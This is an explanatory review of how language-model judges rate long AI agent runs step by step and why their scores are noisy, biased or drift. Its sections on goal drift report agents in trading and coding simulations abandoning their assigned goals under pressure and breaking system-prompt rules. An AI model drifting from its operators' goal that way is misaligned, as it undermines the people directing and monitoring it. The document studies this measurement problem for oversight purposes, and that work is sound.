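# Inconsistency and Drift of Language-Model Judges in Step-by-Step Ratings of Long Agent Runs

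## How a language-model judge rates an agent run step by step

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a trading account. At each step, the model reads the record so far, writes some text and usually calls a tool, whose output is added to the record. The complete ordered record is called the agent run, or trajectory. Some runs are very long. In Vending-Bench, a test described in the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs of more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

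During a long run, an agent can stray from its assigned goal. This is called goal drift if the change lasts, so a single odd step or a temporary detour does not count. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), goal drift is hard to catch because it grows out of actions that each look plausible in context. A person who reads the whole record has a fair chance of finding where the agent strayed, but the reading is slow. In *Counsel*, by Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), professional annotators needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for a data-science run, even though they only had to check errors that a model had already flagged.

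Developers use a second language model, called a judge, to score the agent's output against written instructions, called a rubric. Rubrics vary widely. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate a computer, the judge decides for every step which subgoals the step targets, whether each is feasible at that point, and whether the agent advances or completes it. Under a simpler rubric, the judge gives each step a single number, the adherence score, for how well it serves the assigned goal. Plotting adherence scores against the step number produces a drift curve. People interpret a falling curve as goal drift, which is safe only if the judge applies the same standard throughout the run.

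### One rating, from prompt to number

Suppose a company tells an agent to move its billing code from one payment library to another and change nothing else, and the agent works for 2,000 steps. A judge model rates each step in a separate call, on a scale from 0 (works against the goal) to 10 (fully serves the goal).

At step 1,200 the agent rewrites a logging file. A script builds the judge's prompt from the rubric, the goal in the company's own words, part of the earlier record, the logging edit and a request for an answer in a fixed format. The judge model writes a few sentences of reasoning (the new library may need different log entries, or the edit may be unnecessary tidying) and then a line such as {"score": 6}. The script extracts the 6, checks that it is on the scale and records it for step 1,200.

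Pisupati and colleagues print a prompt of this form. It lists types of error, supplies the agent's tools, the conversation history and the current step, and requires a reply in three labeled parts: reasoning, critique and result. The result is an error label or "none", whereas an adherence judge would give a number. One rule tells the judge to report steps that are merely inefficient, and a rule like that would lower any score. The model's settings also affect its judgments. Annotators rejected 68 of 430 flags from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, at high reasoning effort, and 187 of 453 at low effort. Nobody counted the errors that the judge missed. For measurement, the judge is therefore the model together with its prompt and settings.

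Extracting the score from the judge's answer is the easiest part. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preprint on essay scoring, asked 12 judge models for answers in JSON, a plain-text data format, and reports that the script could read every answer across about 110,000 calls. When a score was not an allowed value, such as 100 on a scale that runs in steps of 40, a rule fixed beforehand changed it to the nearest allowed value.

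The score usually depends partly on chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks one. For the logging edit, the model might give a 6 a probability of 55%, a 7 30% and a 5 15%. It picks the words of its reasoning the same way, so two calls with identical prompts can reach their scores through different arguments.

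### Choices in the setup

The script can make a new call for every step, as Pisupati and colleagues did, so that the prompt contains no earlier ratings, or it can keep one long conversation going, in which the rating of step 1,200 follows 1,199 others. In a shared conversation, the judge can see its earlier ratings, and their influence on its next rating is called carry-over. Carry-over can also occur when a judge rates many steps in one reply. *ARCO* (2026) prompts the judge for a list with an entry for every step and requires the step scores to add up to the run's final reward, so a higher score at one step requires a lower one elsewhere. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) gets five adherence scores, one for each phase of a run, from a single call. This saves calls, but the five scores can't be assumed to be independent.

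The judge's prompt can include all of the run's history or only part of it. *Drift No More?* (2025), a study of multi-turn conversations, gives the judge the full history at every turn. In the billing run, if a step takes 500 tokens, the full-history prompt for step 2,000 would hold about a million tokens, and all 2,000 prompts together would hold about a billion. Including only the latest 20 steps cuts the total to about 20 million, but a judge with only steps 1,181 to 1,200 in its prompt has no record that the company approved the logging change at step 40. With the full history, however, the prompt grows at every step, so the judge's task changes over the run, and any effect of prompt length on scoring looks like a trend over time.

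A live judge rates each step as it happens, early enough for someone to step in. But it has no information about later steps, and Pisupati and colleagues give an example of a judge that flagged a coding agent's reasonable intermediate step too soon. An after-the-fact judge can be given the complete run in its prompt. *MyPCBench* (2026), another test of computer-operating agents, includes the whole action history and every screenshot in each judge call, though it makes one call per rubric item rather than one per step. If the billing agent runs for three weeks, its live judge must run that long too, while a team can rate the finished run in an afternoon and shuffle the order of the steps.

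The model behind a judge's name may change within three weeks if the name is an alias, which the provider can point to a new version. Sunkavalli found that several of the vendors' model names were aliases, and lost access to one judge mid-study when its provider retired it to "legacy" status. A snapshot, which names one fixed model version, guards against silent replacement but not against withdrawal.

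### What a score consists of

Write Y(t, r) for the score that step t receives on repeat r. It helps to treat it as a sum of four parts:

Y(t, r) = A(t) + S(v) + C(t, r) + E(t, r)

A(t) is the true adherence of the step, in practice the score a panel of careful human raters would settle on under the same rubric. It is the only term that concerns the agent. S(v) is the severity of judge version v, which is how far it scores above or below the panel on average, and is negative for a strict judge. C(t, r) is carry-over, which is zero in a fresh call. E(t, r) is judge noise, the unsystematic differences between scores that the same judge gives to the same input in the same setup.

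If five fresh calls on step 1,200 return 6, 7, 6, 5 and 6 with nothing changed between them, the spread is noise. If the judge scores every step 1.5 points below the panel, it has a constant bias, and the drift curve is too low but has the right shape. Judge drift is a systematic change in how the judge scores the same input from one time to another. For example, the judge might give the saved record of step 300 an average of 8 over many calls on Monday, but 6.5 on Friday, after the provider has updated the model. If the agent had reached step 1,000 when the update came, the second half of the live curve would drop by 1.5 points even though the agent's behavior hadn't changed.

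Averaging repeated ratings reduces noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the repeats are independent, the mean of k repeats has a standard deviation of σ/√k. Four calls per step therefore halve it, and 16 calls quarter it but require 32,000 calls for the billing run. Averaging does not change severity, so, as Sunkavalli points out, repeating the ratings gives a more precise number that is still biased. If each repeat rates the step with the same earlier ratings in its context, the carry-over also remains in full. If each repeat is a whole new session, the part of the carry-over that differs between sessions averages out, but the part they share remains. Averaging neighboring steps smooths the curve with fewer calls, but makes it harder to see when the agent's behavior changed.

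Psychometricians, who study measurement by tests and raters, use dependability, φ(k), to measure how reliable the mean of k repeated scores is. It is the share of variance in that mean that reflects real differences between items.

φ(k) = V(items) / (V(items) + V(noise)/k)

With a variance of 4 between steps and a noise variance of 1, φ is 0.80 for one call and 0.94 for four. The formula does not include the judge's severity, so a judge can have a φ close to 1 and still be two points off on every step.

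The four-part sum is a rough version of the many-facet Rasch model from educational testing. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits that model to language models' ratings of summaries. The logarithm of the odds of a rating c + 1 against a rating c equals the summary's quality, minus the rater's severity, minus a term for the aspect of quality under review, minus a threshold for that point on the scale. Severity is positive for a strict rater in this version. Working in log odds keeps every prediction on the scale, whereas the plain sum can go past the end. For example, a true adherence of 10 and a lenient judge at +1 make 11, which no judge can return. Noise can only lower scores at the top of the scale, where a well-behaved run should spend much of its time.

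*PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" in a different sense, for a fixed judge that agrees less with human raters because the cases have changed. Such a judge would still give the same step the same score if it rated it again later. Long runs have this problem too, because their late steps are often of a different kind from the early ones. The equation leaves it out by assuming that the judge is equally severe on every step.

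### Measuring drift without a judge

In some tasks, researchers can compute how well an agent adheres to its goal directly from its actions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimizing the portfolio's carbon emissions, and each time step was a trading quarter. The available stocks were either fast growers with high emissions or slow growers that absorbed carbon, so no purchase served both profit and climate.

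The baseline run had no outside pressure. In the pressure setting, the agent received news articles and emails over 30 quarters that favored the competing goal but contained no order to switch to it. In the goal-switching setting, the agent pursued the competing goal for 2 to 64 quarters as a temporary means to its real goal. It then had to notice that the fund had passed $5 billion and return to its real goal for 10 quarters. The last setting combined pressure with goal-switching.

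Drift through action is the share of the available budget that went into goal-aligned stocks in the baseline, minus the same share in the test run. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction, which applies after a goal switch, is the share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks, minus that share in the baseline. Negative scores count as zero in the average over 20 pairs of runs, so chance differences between paired runs can lift the average above zero even for an agent that does not drift.

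When agents were under pressure and the prompt only stated the goal, action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to ignore everything else, reduced drift significantly for every model but was not enough to prevent it after a goal switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters on the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 of its goal-switching runs and drifted only slightly, through inaction. Inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores, meaning that agents failed to sell the old stocks more than they bought wrong new ones. Replacing the temporary phase with filler text of the same length produced much less drift, and a phase full of nonsense replies produced more drift the longer it lasted. Arike and colleagues take this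 as a sign that agents imitate the pattern in their own record, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant and they call the evidence suggestive.

In this work, a judge only sorted the agents' closing statements about their goals into three classes. The drift scores are calculated from the trading ledger and are the same each time they are recomputed, so judge severity, carry-over and noise do not affect them. The remaining variation comes from the agents themselves. However, the method needs actions that clearly belong to one of two categories, and the billing agent's logging edit does not.

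Later studies mostly measured countable actions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran newer models through the same trading simulation and found almost no drift under pressure, except in GPT-4o mini. When the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the goal. Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026), in *FinPersona-Bench*, tested 18 models over 200 simulated trading days. In a market crash, the gap in behavior between agents that received their mandate once and agents that received it again at every step grew 4.4-fold from the first quarter of the simulation to the last. In *Drift No More?*, by contrast, drift in conversations leveled off, and the judge's scores held steady or rose slightly.

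Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, used both a program and a language-model judge to check the same runs for rule violations. Their coding agents worked through 12 requests under a rule from the system prompt, and the program searched the code for text patterns that showed whether the agent had kept the rule. They preferred this search because the judge's ability to spot intentional drift varied. In one condition without outside pressure, the search showed violations by GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 rising over time, but the judge, which was told to look for openly planned violations, did not confirm them. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents in that condition failed to follow the rule rather than chose to break it.

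## Variation when the same step is rated again

In the earlier example, five fresh calls on step 1,200 of the billing run might return 6, 7, 6, 5 and 6. Test-retest consistency, which some papers call intra-rater reliability, is how closely a judge reproduces its own scores when it rates the same item again. It is different from agreement with humans, which is how closely the judge's scores match those of people who rated the same items, and from agreement between judges, which is how closely the scores of two different models match.

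A judge can be consistent without being unbiased or accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models on choosing the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had the highest test-retest reliability (0.992, where 1 is perfect) but was also the most swayed by the order of the answers. The study presented every pair in both orders, so each position should have won half the time, but one position won about 69% of the time. On questions with objectively correct answers, the model's agreement with the correct labels was the third lowest. A judge that always picked the first answer, or gave every step of a run a 9, would be perfectly consistent.

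Two judges' scores can also correlate about equally well with human scores and still differ from each other. Sunkavalli found that Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar correlations with human essay scores (0.50 and 0.53), yet their average scores were 219 points apart on a scale of 1,000. A constant difference in severity doesn't affect correlation, which depends on the order and spacing of the scores.

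### How sampling produces different scores

The logging edit at step 1,200 had a 15% chance of a 5, a 55% chance of a 6 and a 30% chance of a 7. The average over many calls is 6.15. The variance is the average squared distance from that value:

0.15 × (5 − 6.15)² + 0.55 × (6 − 6.15)² + 0.30 × (7 − 6.15)² = 0.43

Suppose a judge rating the same step on a ten-point scale returns a 5 with probability 0.15, a 6 with probability 0.55 and a 7 with probability 0.30. The standard deviation of its ratings is 0.65 points. Two independent calls match with probability 0.15² + 0.55² + 0.30² = 0.415, so the flip rate, the probability that they differ, is 58.5%. Both numbers describe the same judge, but the flip rate makes it seem much less consistent.

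Temperature changes the probabilities before the model picks a token. If the numbers above apply at temperature 1, then at temperature T each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and all of them are rescaled to add up to 1. Low temperatures favor the likeliest score:

| Temperature | P(5) | P(6) | P(7) | Average | Standard deviation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 55% | 30% | 6.15 | 0.65 | 58.5% |
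| 0.5 | 5% | 73% | 22% | 6.16 | 0.49 | 42% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6 | 0 | 0% |

The last row holds only in theory, because real systems vary somewhat even at temperature zero. Temperature zero also hides some differences between steps. The judge returns its most likely score, so two steps can both get a 6 even if one leans toward a 7 and the other toward a 5. Averaging several calls at a higher temperature preserves that difference.

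The calculation applies to a judge that gives a number immediately. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the score depends on the conclusion it reaches. For example, 70% of calls might conclude that the new payment library needs different log entries and give a 7, while 30% conclude that the edit is unnecessary tidying and give a 4. The score is almost certain once the reasoning is written, but the standard deviation across calls is 1.4 points. Lowering the temperature only for the final number would not reduce this variation.

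### Measures of consistency

The simplest measure is the standard deviation of the repeated scores for one item, which is 0.71 for scores of 6, 7, 6, 5 and 6. It is in the units of the rating scale and does not depend on which other items are in the sample. However, averaging it over a run can hide cases where the scores for most steps never vary and the scores for a few vary a lot.

Percent agreement is the share of pairs of repeats that match exactly, and the flip rate is the share that do not. Five scores make ten pairs, of which three match here, so agreement is 30%. This measure treats a 6 and a 7 as no closer than a 0 and a 10. It also counts matches that would happen by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of a yes/no rating in which one label makes up 95% of the answers. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree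 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. The same problem arises when a judge labels each step of a mostly faithful run "on goal" or "off goal", because most of the labels will be "on goal".

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

α = 1 − D(observed) / D(expected)

D(observed) is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D(expected) is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and researchers conventionally ask for at least 0.8. In the example above, alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.095, or about −0.05. The measure of disagreement depends on the scale. For plain categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For ordered ratings, a mismatch counts for more the further apart the two ratings are, and for numerical scores, disagreement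 is usually the squared difference.

Dependability, φ(k), is instead a ratio of variances. For a single score it is V(items) / (V(items) + V(noise)), and averaging k scores divides V(noise) by k.

For numerical scores, alpha and φ(1) are nearly equal. The average squared difference is 2 × V(noise) between two ratings of the same step, and 2 × (V(items) + V(noise)) between two ratings drawn at random from a long run. Putting these into the formula for alpha gives φ(1).

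Both measures therefore have the same trap. Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If true adherence varies across the steps of a run with a standard deviation of 2 points, then

φ(1) = 4 / (4 + 0.25) = 0.94

If the agent stays on task and true adherence varies by only 0.25 points, then

φ(1) = 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.25) = 0.20

The judge is equally precise in both cases. It looks unreliable on the faithful agent's run because the steps hardly differ, so most of the variation in the scores is noise. Raising φ to 0.80 on that run would take 16 calls per step, only to rank steps that are nearly equal in adherence. An agent that drifts badly makes its judge look more reliable, and so does a test set with some obviously off-goal steps. A φ from one run is a poor guide to another unless the spread of true adherence is similar. The standard deviation per item does not depend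 on that spread, and it is more useful for judging whether a one-point drop could be noise.

### How much judges vary in practice

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges (Llama 3.1 70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3 32B) three times each on three benchmarks, with the same prompts and settings every time and a temperature of 0.6. On SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source article. On SummEval, it rates summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. On MT-Bench, it picks the better of two chatbot conversations or declares a tie.

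On SummaC, alpha was 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Qwen. On MT-Bench, it was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen, the most consistent judge, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs and found no significant change, as expected, because extra runs measure alpha more precisely but do not make the judge more consistent. Adding scored examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning did not improve consistency either. Haldar and Hockenmaier did not test proprietary models, and all three judges are old, so the exact values may not carry over to current models.

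On SummEval, DeepSeek and Qwen were highly consistent with themselves when rating coherence and factual consistency, but alpha was very low for all three judges on fluency. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that a judge's reliability depends heavily on the quality it is rating. That may be right, but alpha alone can't show whether the fluency scores were especially noisy. If most of the summaries were about equally fluent, a little noise would have produced a low alpha, as it does for a faithful agent's run.

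Separating the two requires estimates of both variances, which Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit provides. It covers 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored on five criteria totaling 1,000 points. The other 1,400 are English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people rated every essay. The 12 judges, from four providers, scored each essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7, except that one judge did not score the English essays because its provider had retired it. All 110,571 calls, including side experiments, cost about $460. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data.

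For the Portuguese essays, every judge scored every essay three times, so the total variance can be divided among its sources:

| Source of variance | Variance | Share of total | Standard deviation (points of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same prompt | 13,716 | 56.7% | 117 |
| Differences between essay prompts | 836 | 3.5% | 29 |
| Judge severity | 4,048 | 16.7% | 64 |
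| Judge × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | 59 |
| Judge × prompt | 245 | 1.0% | 16 |
| Repeats (judge noise) | 1,877 | 7.8% | 43 |

The judge × essay component is a judge's consistent disagreement with the other judges about a particular essay, after accounting for that judge's general severity. In an agent run, the equivalent would be a judge that marks down logging edits every time. This disagreement recurs whenever the judge repeats a rating, so averaging the repeats does not remove it. The three sources that involve the choice of judge account for 32% of the variance, about four times as much as noise.

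With the average noise from the table, φ(1) is 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877), or 0.88. Sunkavalli also calculated φ for each judge from its own noise, which differed between judges by a factor of about six. Nine judges reached a φ of 0.80 with one call, and the other three, all Amazon Nova models, needed two.

These are good results, but they depend on the essays' scores differing widely. The scores have a standard deviation of 117 points, 2.7 times that of the noise. Noise of 43 points in 1,000 corresponds to 0.43 on a ten-point scale. On a run where true adherence has a standard deviation of only 0.25 points, a judge with that much noise would have a φ(1) of 0.25. A single adherence score might be even noisier, because the essay total sums five scores whose errors can partly cancel. If those errors are independent, each score has noise equivalent to about 1 point on a ten-point scale.

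### Why temperature matters more in some tasks

Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score 125 of the essays again, three times each, at temperature zero. Depending on the judge, sampling temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the repeat variance at 0.7. At zero, one judge gave the same score to an essay every time. Each judge's average score differed by at most 9 points in 1,000 between the two temperatures, so temperature added noise to these scores without making the judges noticeably stricter or more lenient. These results are for judges that answered almost immediately, because a limit of 100 tokens left no room for long reasoning before the score.

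Other studies report larger effects. Norman and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that judges repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to rate how sycophantic a model's responses were, from −10 (extreme rejection of the user's view) to +10 (extreme flattery). The judge scored each of 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation per response was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

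Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, found that temperature had almost no effect. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark answers to 1,151 structured physics questions from school exams and textbooks, five times each at temperatures 0.4 and 0.8. Between 91% and 97% of the answers got the same mark in all five runs, which is no worse than at temperature zero. The average standard deviation per answer was between 0.015 and 0.052 marks. The average error against human markers also changed little. Without a model solution in the prompt, it was between 18.5% and 19.7% of the available marks at all three temperatures.

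Part of the contrast comes from the units, since the sycophancy scale is 20 points long and the average physics question is worth 1.5 marks. As a share of the scale, the standard deviation was 2.9% at temperature 0.5 and 5% at temperature 1 in the sycophancy study, against roughly 1% to 3.5% in the physics study. The amounts of noise are therefore not very different. It is still unclear why noise rose steeply with temperature in one study and not in the other.

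The most likely reason is that the judge is more certain about some items than others. Temperature only changes how often the judge picks scores to which it already gives some probability. If a judge gives one mark a probability of 98% and the marks on either side 1% each, the standard deviation at temperature 1 is only 0.14, so lowering the temperature can't reduce it much. A structured physics question usually has a definite right answer, so the judge should be close to certain most of the time. There is more room for doubt about how flattering a reply is or how good an essay is.

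The sycophancy study contains some evidence for this. At temperature 0.5, the median standard deviation was zero, so more than half of the 30 responses got the same score all five times. The average was 0.59, so the standard deviations of the remaining 14 or fewer responses must have averaged at least 1.2 points. Even at temperature 1, the median was only 0.45, less than half the average.

The two studies also differ in their prompts, rating scales and highest temperature tested, and neither was designed to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the task. But Yeadon and colleagues also used the same DeepSeek model to mark physics essays, and its total marks varied from run to run even at temperature zero. It is therefore hard to attribute the consistency on structured questions to the model alone.

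An adherence judge will rate both clear-cut and debatable steps in one run. It is clear whether the billing agent installed the payment library it was told to install, so repeated scores should agree, but it is debatable whether rewriting a logging file serves the migration. If noise increases with uncertainty, it will be concentrated in debatable steps, which matter most for catching goal drift because drift tends to build up through actions that each look reasonable. A noise estimate from clear-cut steps would then be too low for debatable ones. Repeating the ratings on a sample that includes both kinds, and reporting the standard deviation for each, would avoid this.

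### What repetition buys

Averaging suits numerical scores, while yes/no verdicts can be put to a vote. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried this on SummaC by taking the majority verdict of the three runs. Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and on inconsistent ones, with human labels as the standard:

| Judge | Single run (average) | Majority of three | Sampling off |
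|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The majority vote gained 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, so repetition can improve accuracy a little. Turning sampling off lowered performance by 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs of the same judge. This is weak evidence for Haldar and Hockenmaier's conclusion that turning it off hurts performance.

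Majority voting favors the judge's usual verdict on each item, whether that verdict is right or wrong. If a judge labels one summary correctly in 70% of its calls, the majority of three calls will be correct 78% of the time, but if it labels another correctly in only 30% of its calls, the majority will be correct 22% of the time. Voting therefore improves overall accuracy when the judge's usual verdict is right more often than wrong, but it doesn't correct the mistakes the judge makes consistently.

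In Sunkavalli's audit, those remaining mistakes were far larger than the noise. With three calls averaged, a judge's root-mean-square error against the human scores was between 165 and 243 points out of 1,000. Averaging three calls reduces the average noise variance from 1,877 to 626. Removing the rest would take an unlimited number of calls and would lower an error of 243 points to about 242, and one of 165 to about 163. Sunkavalli also found that, on three of the four sets of English essays, the best judge's error was larger than the typical difference between the two trained human raters, even with repeated calls.

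A stable ranking can also be wrong. The sycophancy judge's average scores had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the intended level of sycophancy at all three temperatures. Bohacek and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge orders responses correctly despite the noise. However, they drew the 30 responses from three widely separated levels (strong rejection, neutral and strong flattery) and averaged five scores for each response, so noise of about a point could hardly have changed the order. Ranking the steps of an agent run is harder because most of them probably deserve similar scores.

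Yeadon and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 60 scripts of five short physics essays six times. The rank correlation between runs was 0.82 without marking guidance and 0.85 with it, but the correlation with the human ranking averaged 0.15 without guidance and −0.03 with it. These figures can't show that the model's order was wrong, because the human ranking is a poor standard: the five human markers barely agreed with one another (their average rank correlation was 0.05). More runs wouldn't show whether the order was wrong either, because they would only estimate the model's own order more precisely.

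## Why temperature zero does not make a judge repeatable

Five calls on step 1,200 of the billing run may return different scores at temperature zero, even though the judge always takes the likeliest next token. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions, and one of these had a flip rate of 50%.

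Some judges can't always be run at temperature zero. The GPT models in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) accepted a temperature only when their reasoning effort was set to "none".

### From a rounding error to a different score

To choose a token, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every candidate, which involves adding up long lists of numbers. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016,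 which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

Rounding alone would not make a judge vary, because the same additions in the same order produce the same errors. Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of addition to the timing of parallel calculations on the graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, disputes this because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets identical results down to the last bit. According to the post, the main cause is the changing size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. When the batch is large, the GPU can give each sum to one core. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the GPU may split a sum across several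 cores and add the partial totals, which changes the order. Batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server at that moment.

The answer to a request can also vary when the request runs alone. Many servers store their intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them for later prompts that begin the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran requests one at a time and found that this reuse could still change the answer, because the server then computes fewer of the prompt's tokens in one pass. The 2,000 prompts for the billing run all begin with the same rubric and goal, so a score could depend on whether the server still had the results for that beginning stored.

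Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks (called experts), may add another source of variation. If the server limits how many tokens an expert can take from a batch, other customers' tokens can fill an expert and force the judge's tokens elsewhere. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) credits a 2023 blog post by Chann with first describing this for GPT-4. It is unclear how much this matters now. Thinking Machines Lab got identical answers from a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-235B, by fixing only the order of addition, but every request had the same prompt, which is an easy case for routing.

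These errors change the logits only slightly, so they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on 100 math prompts in two 16-bit formats, and 59 of the answers diverged. In those cases, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 were exact ties. In comparable prompts that did not diverge, the median gap was 5.9. The rounding error accumulated in the model did not distinguish the two groups.

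After one token differs, the model continues from a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answers to 350 requests when the server processed them one at a time and when it batched them. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but almost none right after it. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

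A judge's reasoning can diverge in the same way before it reaches a score, but different words often lead to the same result. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write programs in both formats, 26.2% of the programs matched token for token, but 97.6% had the same test outcome. On math problems, switching formats changed whether the final answer was correct for 19% of the prompts. Short answers also varied for 10 of the 11 judges that Sunkavalli reran at temperature zero.

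### How often verdicts change

Ayyagari measured how much this variation changes a judge's verdicts. Four judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), run at temperature zero, evaluated saved answers from ten models ten times each. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judges compared each answer with a fixed reference answer and picked the better one or declared a tie. On MT-Bench, they rated 160 answers per model from 1 to 10, which is closer to giving adherence scores. Ayyagari stopped Sonnet 4.6's AlpacaEval run early to limit costs.

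The flip rate is the waver fraction multiplied by the conditional intensity. The waver fraction is the share of items on which the judge changes its verdict at least once across the repeats, and the conditional intensity is the average flip rate on those items. On Arena-Hard, Gemini changed its verdict on 12.5% of the comparisons. On those comparisons, 39.6% of the pairs of runs disagreed, so the overall flip rate was 4.9%.

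| Judge | Arena-Hard: waver fraction | Arena-Hard: conditional intensity | Arena-Hard: flip rate | AlpacaEval 2: flip rate | MT-Bench: change of leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5% | 39.6% | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 34.0% | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.7% | 37.8% | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.0% | 39.8% | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |

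The waver fractions for the two Sonnet models come from dividing the flip rate by the conditional intensity. The last column shows how often two runs disagreed about which of two models scored higher on a first-turn prompt, or whether the models tied.

The judges differed about 40-fold in how often they wavered, but hardly at all in conditional intensity, the average flip rate among items that wavered. This rate depends on the number of runs. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If one run disagrees with the other nine, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, so a wavering item has a flip rate of at least 20%. An even split between two verdicts gives 25/45, or 56%. If all splits from 1–9 to 9–1 were equally common, the average would be 40.7%, close to what Ayyagari found. With only two runs, every wavering item would have a flip rate of 100%. The waver fraction also depends on the number of runs, because more runs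 give the judge more chances to waver. Comparisons between studies therefore need the same number of runs.

On MT-Bench, Gemini's scores for the same first-turn answer had an average standard deviation of 0.11 points, but its mean score was 9.58 out of 10, which left little room for variation. For second-turn answers, the standard deviation was 0.21. The judge saw these answers without the first turn, so it was hard to assess a response to a request such as "revise your previous answer". A judge that sees only the latest 20 steps of an agent's run could have the same problem, so trimming the history might make its scores less repeatable as well as less informed.

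### Stable rankings and unstable verdicts

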